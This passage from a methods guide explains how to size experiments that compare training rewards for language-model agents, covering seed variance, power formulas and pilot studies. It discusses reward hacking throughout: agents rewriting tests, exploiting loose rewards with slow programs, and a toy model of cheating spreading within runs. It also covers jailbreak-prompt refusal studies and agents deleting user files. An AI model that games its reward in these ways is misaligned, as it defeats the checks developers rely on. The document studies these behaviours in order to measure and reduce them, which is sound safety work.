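The three Greek-reasoning runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. They had built five new training datasets in response to such effects. They had also predicted that selecting examples with well-structured reasoning would add more than 2 points, but it added 0.5 over a random sample of the same size. The only accuracy effect they kept was a 6.9-point difference between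 training recipes, estimated from 15 separately trained models.

A real effect can also be much larger than the variation between runs. In the 32B runs of Zheng and colleagues, models trained with one of the looser rewards wrote programs that were too slow or used too much memory on 17.3% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 8.7% under the strictest reward. The difference is almost eight standard deviations, so three runs per reward were plenty. The share of problems solved hardly differed, at 61.7% and 61.6%.

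The small standard deviations from *MLToolBench*, 0.6 to 1.0 points, need more caution. It tested each agent in 250 episodes on familiar tasks and 100 on unfamiliar ones. If these episodes were independent and equally difficult, episode noise alone would produce standard deviations of about 3 and 5 points. Using the same tasks and evaluation seeds for every run reduces this noise, and the close agreement between runs may partly be luck. On unfamiliar tasks, the additional score raised success from 43% to 48%. This gain is about six standard errors when calculated from the spread of the three runs, but only about 1.2 when calculated from the noise expected from independent episodes. The gain on familiar tasks, nearly 21 points, is convincing by either calculation.

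In Wang and colleagues' study, the typical standard deviation was just under 2 points, but it reached 5.6 for mathematics and 6.9 for programming. Much of this variation may come from the data rather than the training itself. Two runs of the same agent on the same base model chose largely different datasets, and one run spent its entire final round on programming examples. The figures are suitable for planning repeats of the whole procedure, including data selection, but are probably too high for repeated training on fixed data.

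A planner without runs of her own could start from a standard deviation of 3 points, near the value from Chang and colleagues, and check whether the study would still be useful if the true value were 5 or 7. The earlier example of a 10% misbehaviour rate assumed 5 points, which is plausible but towards the upper end for an overall score. A measure such as answer format can vary far more. Once she has her own runs, she should replace any borrowed figure with one from them.

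### Safety-relevant behaviour and task scores

Unsafe behaviour may vary more between runs than task scores do, because training pushes every run towards a high score, while behaviour that the reward doesn't measure can differ between runs. In earlier studies reviewed by Chang and colleagues, some models that differed only in their seeds had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions and differed in measured bias.

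Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison in the table, because one of the two kinds of failure they measure, a slow program that passes only the small tests, exploits the loose reward. The rate of this failure had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with at most 0.5 for the share of problems solved. But the two measures evidently come from different sets of problems, because the two kinds of failure make up about 55% of attempts at the hard problems, which leaves at most 45% solved, and the reported share is 62%. There are only 123 hard problems, and sampling ten programs for each could alone add about a point of noise. The extra variation may therefore come from the smaller set of problems rather than from the behaviour.

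Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that some measures varied widely across the same three runs and others barely varied. The share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, a far wider range than that of accuracy. The run with the most missing final lines also had the lowest accuracy, so the two measures were not independent. However, all three models reasoned in Greek almost without exception. The fine-tuning examples taught Greek reasoning so thoroughly that this measure was at its ceiling and had little room to vary. Typical reasoning length also stayed between 132 and 152 words.

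Their logic test shows how an average can hide a change in behaviour. The model had to classify statements as true, false or unknown. In one comparison, changing only the seed cut the share of true statements classified correctly from 85% to 17%, while results on the other two classes stayed the same. The new model tended to answer "unknown". A safety measurement that depends on such a default, such as whether the model refuses ambiguous requests, could shift just as abruptly.

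There is much better evidence on which requests a model refuses than on how much its overall refusal rate varies relative to task scores. Chang and colleagues gave each model 3,212 prompts written to get around its safety training, sampled 20 responses to each, and correlated response rates across prompts for pairs of models. The correlations below correct for sampling noise, so two identical models would have a correlation of 1.

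| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither pretraining run nor data | 0.779 |

Two pretraining runs on the same data differed almost as much as runs on different data. The same type of attack worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs pretrained separately on the same data. The weaknesses found in one model are therefore a poor guide to those of a retrained version, even if both answer the same share of harmful prompts.

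Overall rates were unreliable too. In 23% of cases, when Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets by testing one model trained on each, they got the opposite order from the one they got using all the models. But they did not report a task score for the same models, so their results can't show whether refusal varies more than ability.

No study in the table compares a task score with a safety-relevant behaviour using equally large tests and more than a few runs. The evidence does show that the variation in one measure is a poor estimate of the variation in another. The reward can also affect the variation. In *Why2Speak*, the standard deviation of the same measure was almost four times as large under one reward as under the other. A planner should calculate the standard deviation of the exact measure she intends to compare.

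### Larger models

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the larger model's results varied less between identical runs. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points for the 32B model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7B model. The pattern held for all three rewards with repeated runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the two models also differed in pretraining, fine-tuning and the length of reinforcement learning, so size may not be the cause.

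*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison with much smaller models. It covers five sizes from one family, between 14 million and 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size, and measures how much next-token predictions differed between seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, and this happened faster as model size increased. The smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. This supports the idea that larger models vary less, but similar predictions of ordinary text don't guarantee similar behaviour by a trained agent.

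Chang and colleagues found little trend with model size in the correlation between separate pretraining runs on refusals. For one dataset, the correlation was 0.784 for models with 150 million weights, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with 1 billion.

The results for the largest models in the table conflict. *MLToolBench* and Kirouane and Petrocheilos used closely related 35B models, but *MLToolBench* measured standard deviations of at most 1.0 point, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured 4.4 points. Both models are "mixtures of experts", which process each token with only a small part of their weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wondered whether this design amplifies variation, but the *MLToolBench* runs suggest that it doesn't always. The studies also differ in training method, task and test noise, any of which could matter more than model size. Each standard deviation comes from only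 three runs, so chance could also explain a good part of the gap. These results therefore don't justify planning fewer runs merely because a model is large.

### Why runs diverge

Very small differences between training runs are enough to produce different models. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with the same seed, the same data order and bit-for-bit identical starting weights. Only the hardware, the software and the rounding of calculations could differ. After safety training, models from these reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run. The correlation was 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run, so repeating the seed preserved less than a fifth of the extra correlation gained by sharing a pretraining run. In a further test, sharing only the starting weights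 or only the data order made no detectable difference.

Fehlauer and colleagues tracked how similar models with different seeds were during pretraining. In the first few hundred steps, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use the surrounding text to make predictions, each apparently in its own way. All the models kept improving throughout, so progress on the training objective is a poor guide to whether two runs are becoming more alike. By the end, the models agreed well on frequent words, but they agreed less on rare words than they had before training. An agent's rare behaviours may also differ more between runs, because training provides few examples that would make the runs alike.

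Reinforcement learning adds the feedback loop described earlier, in which each successful cheat makes further cheats more likely. A chance event in one attempt out of thousands can therefore determine what the agent does in most of its attempts a few dozen training steps later.

### A simple model of one run

A small calculation shows what this loop does to the results of many runs. Suppose an agent is learning to solve puzzles and could also cheat by rewriting the test. Let the odds of cheating be the rate of cheating divided by the rate of not cheating. A simple learning rule multiplies these odds at every step:

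new odds = old odds × exp( *k* × (reward for cheating − reward for a usual attempt) )

Here *k* sets the speed of learning. The invented numbers below describe a run with reward A, which gives 1 whenever the test passes.

1. At the start, the agent cheats in one attempt out of 10,000 and makes 100 attempts per step. The chance that a given step contains a cheat is about 1%. Until one occurs, there is nothing to reinforce and the cheating rate stays the same.
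2. The first cheat succeeds while nearly all other attempts fail. The large reward relative to the other attempts raises the odds of cheating to 1 in 100.
3. From then on, a cheat earns 1 and a usual attempt earns about 0. With *k* = 0.231, the odds double every three steps.
4. At step 100, agents that still mostly try to solve the puzzles learn to do so. Honest attempts now also earn 1, the difference in reward is zero, and the cheating rate stops changing. Agents that cheat almost all the time have too few honest attempts to learn from, and they continue to cheat.

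The timing of the first cheat then determines the final result.

| Step of the first cheat | Steps of growth | Final cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 99.9% |
| 70 | 30 | 91% |
| 80 | 20 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 9% |
| 95 | 5 | 3% |
| None by step 100 | 0 | 0.01% |

Most runs end with a very high or very low cheating rate, depending on when the first cheat occurs. In 50% of runs it occurs by step 70, and these runs end with a cheating rate above 90%. In 41% it occurs in the last ten or so steps or never, and these end below 10%. The other 9% end in between. The average cheating rate is about 55%, with a standard deviation of about 48 points, but hardly any runs are near the average.

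Reward B's penalty of 0.50 halves the advantage of cheating in step 3, so the odds of cheating double every six steps instead of every three. If all other numbers stay the same, the share of runs with a cheating rate above 90% at step 100 falls from 50% to 34%. The penalty prevents or delays the takeover in some runs, but in others the agent still cheats almost all the time. The average cheating rate falls by about 10 percentage points, to 45%, but this doesn't mean a typical agent cheats 10 points less.

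The model is much simpler than real training, where agents face many different puzzles, can find several cheats, and improve at honest solving gradually. More gradual improvement would put more runs between the two clusters. The clusters depend on the behaviour being rare at the start and growing quickly once the agent has found it.

### Two clusters in real runs

The Greek-reasoning runs may fall into two clusters, since one result was well below the other two, but three runs are too few to tell. These runs involved no reinforcement learning, so the loop in the model can't be the cause. The two runs in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that improved by very different amounts did use reinforcement learning, and they may also belong to different clusters. Henderson and colleagues concluded from their ten HalfCheetah runs that averaging over different seeds can produce learning curves that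 don't seem to come from the same distribution.

The runs of Zheng and colleagues show no sign of clusters. Under each reward, their rates of slow programs stayed within about a point of each other, and the differences between rewards developed steadily during training. One likely reason is that the model often writes slow programs from the beginning, so the algorithm has plenty of examples in every run and doesn't need a lucky discovery. If this is right, a planner can estimate how much runs will vary by checking how often the model shows the behaviour before training. A rate of several percent suggests moderate variation between runs, while a rate near zero, together with a large reward for the behaviour, suggests that clusters are possible.

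Clusters make a small pilot study misleading. In the simple model with reward A, three runs will all end above 90% or all end below 10% about one time in five. The researcher would then measure a small standard deviation and conclude that training is consistent. Rarer failures are even easier to miss. If one in three Greek-reasoning runs collapses, 30% of three-run studies will contain no collapsed run. The standard deviation in such a study could be a few tenths of a point, instead of the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured. With ten runs, the chance of missing the collapse falls below 2%.

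The standard deviation also describes two clusters of results poorly, even when the study has enough runs to reveal both. Two arms can have the same average and standard deviation while one has a few disastrous runs and the other has moderate scatter. Plotting every run's result, rather than a bar with an error line, shows the difference. If the points form two groups, the share of runs in the bad group is often a more informative outcome than the average.

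### How often studies repeat their runs

Many studies include too few runs for any of these checks. A 2026 review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity found that 38 did not discuss multiple runs and only 22 analysed the variance. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues complained that researchers often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number. Selecting the best runs is worse than having few, because it hides the failures that make up a second cluster.

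Studies that repeat training runs often do so for only some of their results. Zheng and colleagues trained models in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a programming tool, and work in a full computer terminal. They repeated runs only for reasoning alone, and for three of the six rewards. Wang and colleagues used three seeds for two of their AI agents and one run per base model for the third. They also compared three harnesses, the software through which a model acts, with one run each. The average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points, and they attributed the range to the harness. Without repeated runs, chance could explain at least part of it.

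Chang and colleagues say that tests of resistance to harmful prompts usually examine one finished model. They found that, for claims about the data or safety training used to produce the model, testing models from three pretraining runs instead of one reduced the standard error from 3.4 to 2.0 points. The smaller error is still more than half the typical difference between the datasets they compared.

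## Calculating the number of runs for a difference in averages

Identical training runs of a language model often end a few percentage points apart, and the size of this spread determines how many runs a comparison of two rewards needs. The calculation has five steps:

1. Name the smallest difference between the arms' averages that would matter, Δ.
2. Estimate the between-run standard deviation of the outcome measure, σ.
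3. Choose the significance level and the power, usually 5% and 80%.
4. Compute the number of runs per arm, *N*.
5. Add a margin, because σ is only an estimate and some runs will crash.

The smallest difference that matters, Δ, depends on the decision the study is for. Suppose a penalty for cheating slows training, and a developer would accept the slowdown only if the cheating rate fell by at least 3 percentage points. Then Δ is 3 points. A study sized to detect 3 points will usually miss a true difference of 1 point, but the developer would keep the old reward in that case anyway.

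### Deriving the formula

The average of *N* runs has a standard error of σ/√*N*. The difference between two such averages has a standard error √2 times as large, or σ√(2/*N*).

A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces such a result only 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would fall short of this threshold and miss it. For only 20% to fall short, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The study therefore has 80% power when

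Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*N*)

Solving for *N*, and writing *d* for the effect size Δ/σ, gives

*N* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

This formula treats σ as known, but the final test estimates it from the same few runs. The test therefore raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 with five runs per arm and 2.78 with three. Adding 1.96²/4, or about one run per arm, roughly corrects the formula. *Quantification Assays for Total and Polyglutamine-Expanded Huntingtin Proteins*, a laboratory study, uses the same correction in its one-sided form. For large effects the correction is slightly too small, and statistical software that does the exact calculation is a better choice.

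| Effect size | Runs per arm, simple formula | Runs per arm, exact | Difference if σ is 3 points | Difference if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 394 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 26 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |

*What Broke & Why* applies the simple formula to reinforcement learning of language models. Assuming a standard deviation of about 5 points, it calculates that 16 runs per arm are needed to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The correction adds one run to each figure. The book also describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three runs. This contradicts its own formula. Three runs per arm would detect a true gain of that size only about 16% of the time.

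For the developer who cares about a 3-point difference, the number of runs depends heavily on the standard deviation, σ. If σ is 3 points, the suggested starting value for a planner without runs of her own, she needs 17 runs per arm. She needs 45 if it is 5 points and 87 if it is 7. At $106 per run, as in the earlier budget example, the whole study costs about $3,600, $9,500 or $18,400, respectively.

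### Changing the inputs

An experiment with 80% power has a one in five chance of missing a difference that matters. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 in the formula with 1.28, and the number of runs for an effect size of 1 rises from 17 to 23 per arm. Lowering the significance level to 1% at 80% power replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and requires 26 runs per arm. A team that compares five new rewards with the old one might choose this level, because five tests at 1% each limit the overall chance of a false positive to at most about 5%.

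If the two arms have different standard deviations, σ² in the formula becomes the average of the two variances. This formula is equivalent to the one in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*.

The two groups of runs also don't have to be the same size. Developers often have many runs of the old reward on record and none of the new one. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* gives a general formula for unequal groups. For an effect size of 1, a developer with 40 runs of reward A needs only 11 of reward B to match the power of 17 runs of each. Even with unlimited old runs, the developer would need at least 8 new ones. The old runs are usable only if everything except the reward was the same as in the new runs, including the software and hardware.

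Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs, because *N* depends on σ². In one experiment in *What Broke & Why*, a model whose weights were compressed to 4 bits varied about a third as much between runs as the 16-bit version, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. This saving depends on two estimated standard deviations. If each came from three runs, one would be at least three times the other about one time in five, even if the two models were equally variable. The conclusion would also be about the compressed model, which may not be the one the developer intends to release.

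### A worked example

Colas and colleagues worked through the procedure in their 2018 tutorial, comparing two versions of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the simulated HalfCheetah robot. To make the agent try new things, one version adds random noise to its actions and the other adds noise to the weights of its network. Their pilot study, a small preliminary experiment, used five runs of each version.

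| Version | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in actions | 3,523 | 1,341 |
| Noise in weights | 4,905 | 990 |

The difference of 1,382 was not significant (p = 0.1). The researchers then calculated that a study would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs per arm and 19% of the time with ten, and chose ten.

The formula above gives a larger number, 13 runs per arm. Averaging the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of √((1,341² + 990²)/2) = 1,179, so the effect size is 1,382/1,179 = 1.17. Dividing 15.7 by 1.17² gives 11.4, and the small-sample correction raises this to 12.4, which rounds up to 13.

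The discrepancy arises because Colas and colleagues planned for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction and so has a lower threshold. A two-sided test would miss the difference about 63% of the time with five runs per arm and about 30% with ten. The p-value of 0.1 they report for the pilot is two-sided, which doesn't match their plan. For safety questions a two-sided test is usually right, because a developer would want to know if a penalty increased cheating.

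The main study reported means of 3,690 and 5,323, with standard deviations of 1,086 and 1,454, and p = 0.0037. Recalculating from these means and standard deviations gives p of about 0.011 for a two-sided test, which is still significant.

The example is also weak because it takes the difference to be detected from the pilot. Five runs per arm give only a rough estimate of that difference, with a 95% confidence interval from about −360 to 3,130. If the true difference were 700, and 700 points mattered, the study would need 46 runs per arm. The trial protocol *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff* recommends choosing the effect size by clinical judgement, since pilots are typically too small to estimate it. In a comparison of rewards, the developer would similarly decide what difference matters and use the pilot mainly to estimate σ.

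### How far a pilot study can mislead

A small pilot also gives an imprecise estimate of σ. After three runs, the true value may be anywhere from about half the estimate to six times it. Because *N* depends on the square of σ, the required number of runs could be anywhere from about a quarter of the calculated number to forty times it. The standard deviation of three normally distributed results is below the true value 63% of the time, so a planner who relies on it will more often train too few runs than too many.

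The table shows what happens if a pilot suggests an effect size of 1, which calls for 17 runs per arm. It assumes normally distributed results and, for two-arm pilots, equal variances. The run counts are approximate.

| Pilot | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per arm across that interval | Runs per arm with a cautious σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs in one arm | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6 to 620 | 150 |
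| 3 runs per arm | 0.60 to 2.9 | 7 to 130 | 60 |
| 5 runs per arm | 0.68 to 1.9 | 9 to 59 | 37 |
| 10 runs per arm | 0.76 to 1.5 | 10 to 35 | 27 |
| 20 runs per arm | 0.82 to 1.3 | 12 to 27 | 23 |

The last column uses a method from the same trial protocol. The planner replaces the estimate of σ with a one-sided 90% upper confidence limit, which falls below the true value only one time in ten. For the HalfCheetah pilot, this raises the planned number of runs per arm from 13 to 28.

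Colas and colleagues calculated what happens when a pilot underestimates the standard deviation. In their example, the true standard deviation is 1, the difference to be detected is 0.9, and the study needs 17 runs per arm. If the pilot underestimates both arms' standard deviations by 0.4, the calculation gives 7 runs per arm, which would detect the difference slightly less than half the time instead of the intended 80% of the time. These figures are again for a one-sided test. For a two-sided test, the same pilot gives 9 runs per arm when the study needs 21. Five runs of a single arm underestimate the standard deviation by at least 0.4 about one time in six. Pooling both arms of the pilot reduces this to about one time in seventeen.

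To avoid the problem, Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and a main study larger than the calculation suggests. Medical statisticians recommend even larger pilots. *Sample size requirements for pilot randomised controlled trials with continuous outcomes* (Teare, Hayman and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations in which adding ten more patients improved the precision of the estimated standard deviation by less than 10% once the pilot had 70 in total. Even then, a trial planned from the pilot's estimate had only about a 50% chance of reaching its intended power. The estimate is too low about half the time, so the main study needs extra runs even when the pilot is large enough to remove the bias of small pilots.

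A 20-run pilot is often too expensive when each run trains a large language model, and it can require more runs than the main study. The researcher can instead estimate σ from earlier experiments that measured the same behaviour in the same kind of model. Three experiments with two arms each and three runs per arm provide 12 degrees of freedom for estimating σ, compared with 4 from one such experiment, as long as their true standard deviations are similar. The researcher can also count the pilot runs towards the main study. If she does, she should use the pilot's estimate of σ, but not the difference between its arms, to decide how many runs to add.

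The margin should also cover lost runs. If hardware faults ruin one run in ten, a study that needs 17 runs per arm should plan for 19. Runs in which training collapses are different, because the reward may have caused the collapse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends writing the exclusion rule before the experiment and reporting how many runs the rule removed. It also treats the crash rate as a separate measure.

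### The calculation for Why2Speak

*Why2Speak* provides the data for the same calculation with a language model. It tested a bonus for decisions that depend on the agent's reasoning, with three runs in each of two arms. The arms differed by 0.056 in the dependence gap, and their standard deviations of 0.091 and 0.024 give a pooled value of 0.067. The effect size is therefore about 0.8, and the p-value is about 0.4.

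Before rounding, the effect size is 0.835. Dividing 15.7 by its square gives 22.5, and the correction raises this to 23.5, so detecting a true difference of 0.056 would take 24 runs per arm. With the three runs per arm that Mendi and Bent trained, the chance of detecting it would be only about 12%. The 42 additional runs across both arms would occupy one graphics processor for about four to five days. That is a modest amount of compute for an 8B model, but the same number of runs would take a very large amount for a frontier model.

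The figure of 24 is uncertain. If both arms have the same true standard deviation, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 0.040 to 0.19, which means that between about 10 and about 190 runs are needed per arm. The cautious estimate in the last column of the table above gives 86 runs per arm. The assumption of equal variances is also doubtful, because the spread of the runs differed so much between the two arms.

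The observed difference may also be the wrong one to plan for. Planning for the smallest improvement that would be useful can save more computing than refining the statistics. The untrained model had a dependence gap of 0.126. A researcher who considered the bonus worthwhile only if it raised the gap by at least 0.10 would plan for an effect size of 1.5 and need 9 runs per arm, if 0.067 is the right standard deviation.

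### Checking the formula against real training runs

The formula assumes normally distributed results, but results from training runs can be skewed or form clusters. For their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained two algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. They repeatedly drew small samples from these runs, shifted one algorithm's results to create a known effect size, and counted how often each statistical test found the difference. They did the same with artificial normal distributions. The table gives the results for Welch's t-test, which allows the arms to have different standard deviations.

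| Effect size | Runs per arm | Power, normal distributions | Power, real runs | Runs per arm from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 69% | 72% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 94% | 95% | 64 |
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 59% | 17 |
| 1 | 20 | 86% | 88% | 17 |
| 2 | 5 | 77% | 75% | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 99% | 98% | 6 |

The real runs gave almost the same power as the normal distributions, and both agree with the formula. Artificial results split into two equal clusters also gave similar power, 87% for an effect size of 1 with 20 runs. Clusters therefore don't invalidate the calculation for averages, but they can make σ much larger and a small pilot's estimate of σ much less accurate.

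The guide's text is less precise than its tables. It recommends about 100 runs per arm for an effect size of 0.5 and about 20 for an effect size of 1. These are the smallest sample sizes in the tables that exceed 80% power, but the researchers didn't test any between 50 and 100 or between 10 and 20. For an effect size of 2, the text recommends "a bit more than 10" in one place and 5 to 10 in another, and the tables support 5 to 10.

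There is another discrepancy in the comparison of SAC and TD3 without any artificial shift, where the effect size was 0.93. According to the text, comparing the means takes 10 to 15 runs per arm and comparing the medians takes 15 to 20, but the column headings in the table behind these figures appear to be in the wrong order. With two runs per arm, this table shows zero power for the t-tests, while all the other tables show zero power for the rank-based tests, which compare medians. It also shows 93% power for the t-test with 15 runs, which can't be right because the same test on the same distributions reached only 88% with 20 runs and a larger effect size of 1.

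With the headings corrected, comparing the means takes 15 to 20 runs, and the formula gives 20. The guide also says that with five runs per arm, the effect would have to be three to four times larger to be detected. But its tables and the formula both give a detectable effect size of about 2, only slightly more than twice 0.93.

When results are far from normal or the researcher plans to use an unusual test, she can estimate power by simulation instead. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) provides an example. It compared a training method with four others in a noisy environment, using five seeds each, and found no significant difference in worst-case results. To see whether five seeds had been enough, the researchers took these steps:

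1. They divided each method's five results by their geometric mean, a kind of average suited to ratios, which left only the variation between seeds.
2. They drew *n* of these values at random for each of two methods, allowing repeats.
3. They multiplied one method's values by 1.5, to represent a worst case 50% worse.
4. They applied the planned significance test and recorded whether it found the difference.

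After 4,000 simulated experiments, the estimated power was 33% with 5 seeds, 69% with 10 and 84% with 15. The researchers then tested with 15 real seeds and found a significant difference from every other method. This kind of simulation does not assume that results are normally distributed, but it depends entirely on the pilot. Five values are unlikely to include a rare bad run, and resampling them understates their spread by about a tenth on average, so the true power may be lower.

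### When three runs are enough

Three runs per arm have 80% power only for effect sizes of about 3.1 or more. That is a difference of just over 9 points if the standard deviation is 3 points, and more than 15 if it is 5. Some differences are this large, such as the gain of nearly 21 points on familiar tasks in *MLToolBench*. Three runs per arm would be enough to detect that gain even if the true standard deviation were 5 points, because the effect size would be about 4.

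The table below shows the smallest effect size that a given number of runs can detect with 80% power. A team with a fixed budget can use it to decide whether the study is worth doing.

| Runs per arm | Smallest detectable effect size | Difference if σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The first few additional runs reduce the detectable difference the most. Going from three runs per arm to five reduces it by a third and takes four more training runs in total, while going from ten to twenty reduces it by about the same proportion but takes twenty more.

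### Simulations with cheap runs

Some experiments on incentives don't require training a large model. In agent-based modelling, a researcher simulates many simple agents, such as drivers, traders or households, and observes the results of their interactions. She might change what the agents are rewarded for and measure how often they cooperate. Each run, with its own random seed, is called a replication. If the agents follow fixed rules or learn very simple ones, a replication may take only seconds, so the researcher can run thousands and has to decide when to stop.

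The simplest rule is to use a fixed number of runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, which covers simulation studies in engineering, gives 10 seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as a comfortable number. Ten seeds per arm can detect an effect size of 1.3, and 30 can detect 0.74. Whether either is enough depends on the size of the difference that matters, so the number of runs still has to be calculated.

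Agent-based modellers also choose the number of replications using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They compute it for 10 replications, then for 50, 100, 500 and so on, and stop when it no longer changes appreciably. By then they have a reliable estimate of the variation, which a three-run pilot can't provide. But they may still have too few replications to compare two arms. If the standard deviation settles at 5 points after 100 replications, a study with 100 per arm can detect a difference of 2 points but will usually miss a difference of 1. The coefficient also becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero, as it is for rare behaviours.

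A better rule is to stop at a chosen precision. The researcher decides how wide the 95% confidence interval for the difference may be, for example plus or minus *h*, and runs replications until it is that narrow. The number per arm is approximately

*N* = 2 × (1.96 × σ/*h*)²

With a standard deviation of 5 points, estimating the difference to within plus or minus 1 point takes about 190 replications per arm, and half a point takes about 770. The researcher should start with at least 30 or so, because a very small first batch may by chance show little variation, which would end the study too early. It is reasonably safe to stop once the confidence interval reaches a chosen width, because the width depends on the variation and not on which arm is ahead. But a researcher who adds replications and tests after every batch, stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, will eventually find a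 "significant" difference even if there is none.

Simulations also let researchers expose both arms to the same chance events. The guide illustrates this with two rules for scheduling computer jobs. For each seed, the program generates one list of arrival times and job sizes and runs both rules on it. The researcher then analyses the difference within each pair. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, the number of pairs needed is about 7.85/(Δ/*s*)², plus two for the small-sample correction. When the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.9, detecting an effect size of 0.5 takes about 9 pairs instead of 64 separate runs per arm.

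By the guide's formula, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations of the paired difference takes about 200 pairs. One of the guide's captions gives nearly 80, but 80 pairs would have only about 42% power, so planners should use the formula. When training large models, even runs with the same seed soon diverge, so pairing rarely reduces the number of runs needed, and the formula for separate arms is safer for planning.

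Almost any change to a simulation has some effect, so with enough replications almost every comparison becomes statistically significant. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points and each arm has 10,000 replications. The standard error of the difference is then 0.07 points, and the study has 80% power to detect a difference of only 0.2 points. A change in the reward that lowers cheating from 10.0% to 9.8% would usually be significant, though few people would care about a difference that small.

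The researcher should therefore compare the confidence interval with the smallest difference that matters. If the observed difference is 0.2 points, the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. If only differences of 2 points or more matter, the two rewards are practically equivalent in this simulation, despite a p-value of about 0.005. At this precision, errors in the model's assumptions are usually far larger than the error from chance. The guide suggests changing the inputs by plausible amounts, repeating the comparison, and treating the result as fragile if a 20% change to one input distribution reverses it. After the first few hundred replications, such checks are usually a better use of computing time than more seeds.

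## Rare behaviours and claims that a reward does no harm

Comparing averages can show that a new reward reduces cheating. Two other claims matter at least as much for safety: that a reward almost never produces a dangerous agent, and that a change made for a different reason, such as faster training, doesn't make behaviour worse. Showing either one often takes more runs than showing an improvement.

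### Rare in every run or common in a few

Suppose agents trained with a certain reward delete a user's files in 1% of episodes on average. Every agent might delete files in 1% of its episodes, or one agent in 50 might do so in 50% of its episodes and the rest never. These two patterns need different tests.

| Test | Chance of seeing a deletion if every agent has a 1% rate | Chance if one agent in 50 has a 50% rate |
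|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 100 episodes | 63% | 2% |
| 1 run, 1,000 episodes | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 10 runs, 100 episodes each | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 50 runs, 20 episodes each | over 99.9% | 64% |

Testing one agent for more episodes soon reveals a behaviour that every agent shows occasionally, but it doesn't help find one that only a few agents show, because the tested agent probably isn't one of them. A developer rarely knows in advance which pattern applies. If a behaviour starts rare and then grows quickly, as in the two-cluster outcomes described earlier, she should expect it to be concentrated in some runs.

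Runs can also differ in when a behaviour begins, as they do with reward hacking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found large differences in starting point between reinforcement learning runs that trained language models to give harmful advice, and it advises readers to look at each seed's curve as well as the averages.

### What a clean set of runs can show

Suppose a researcher trains *N* agents, classifies each as good or bad by a rule she wrote beforehand, and finds no bad ones. If the true share of bad runs is *p*, one run is good with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* independent runs are good with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

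(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

| Runs, none of them bad | Upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After three good runs, the data are still compatible with a reward that produces a bad agent nearly two times out of three. After *N* good runs, where *N* is about ten or more, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data is approximately 3/*N*. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a trial shows no case of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

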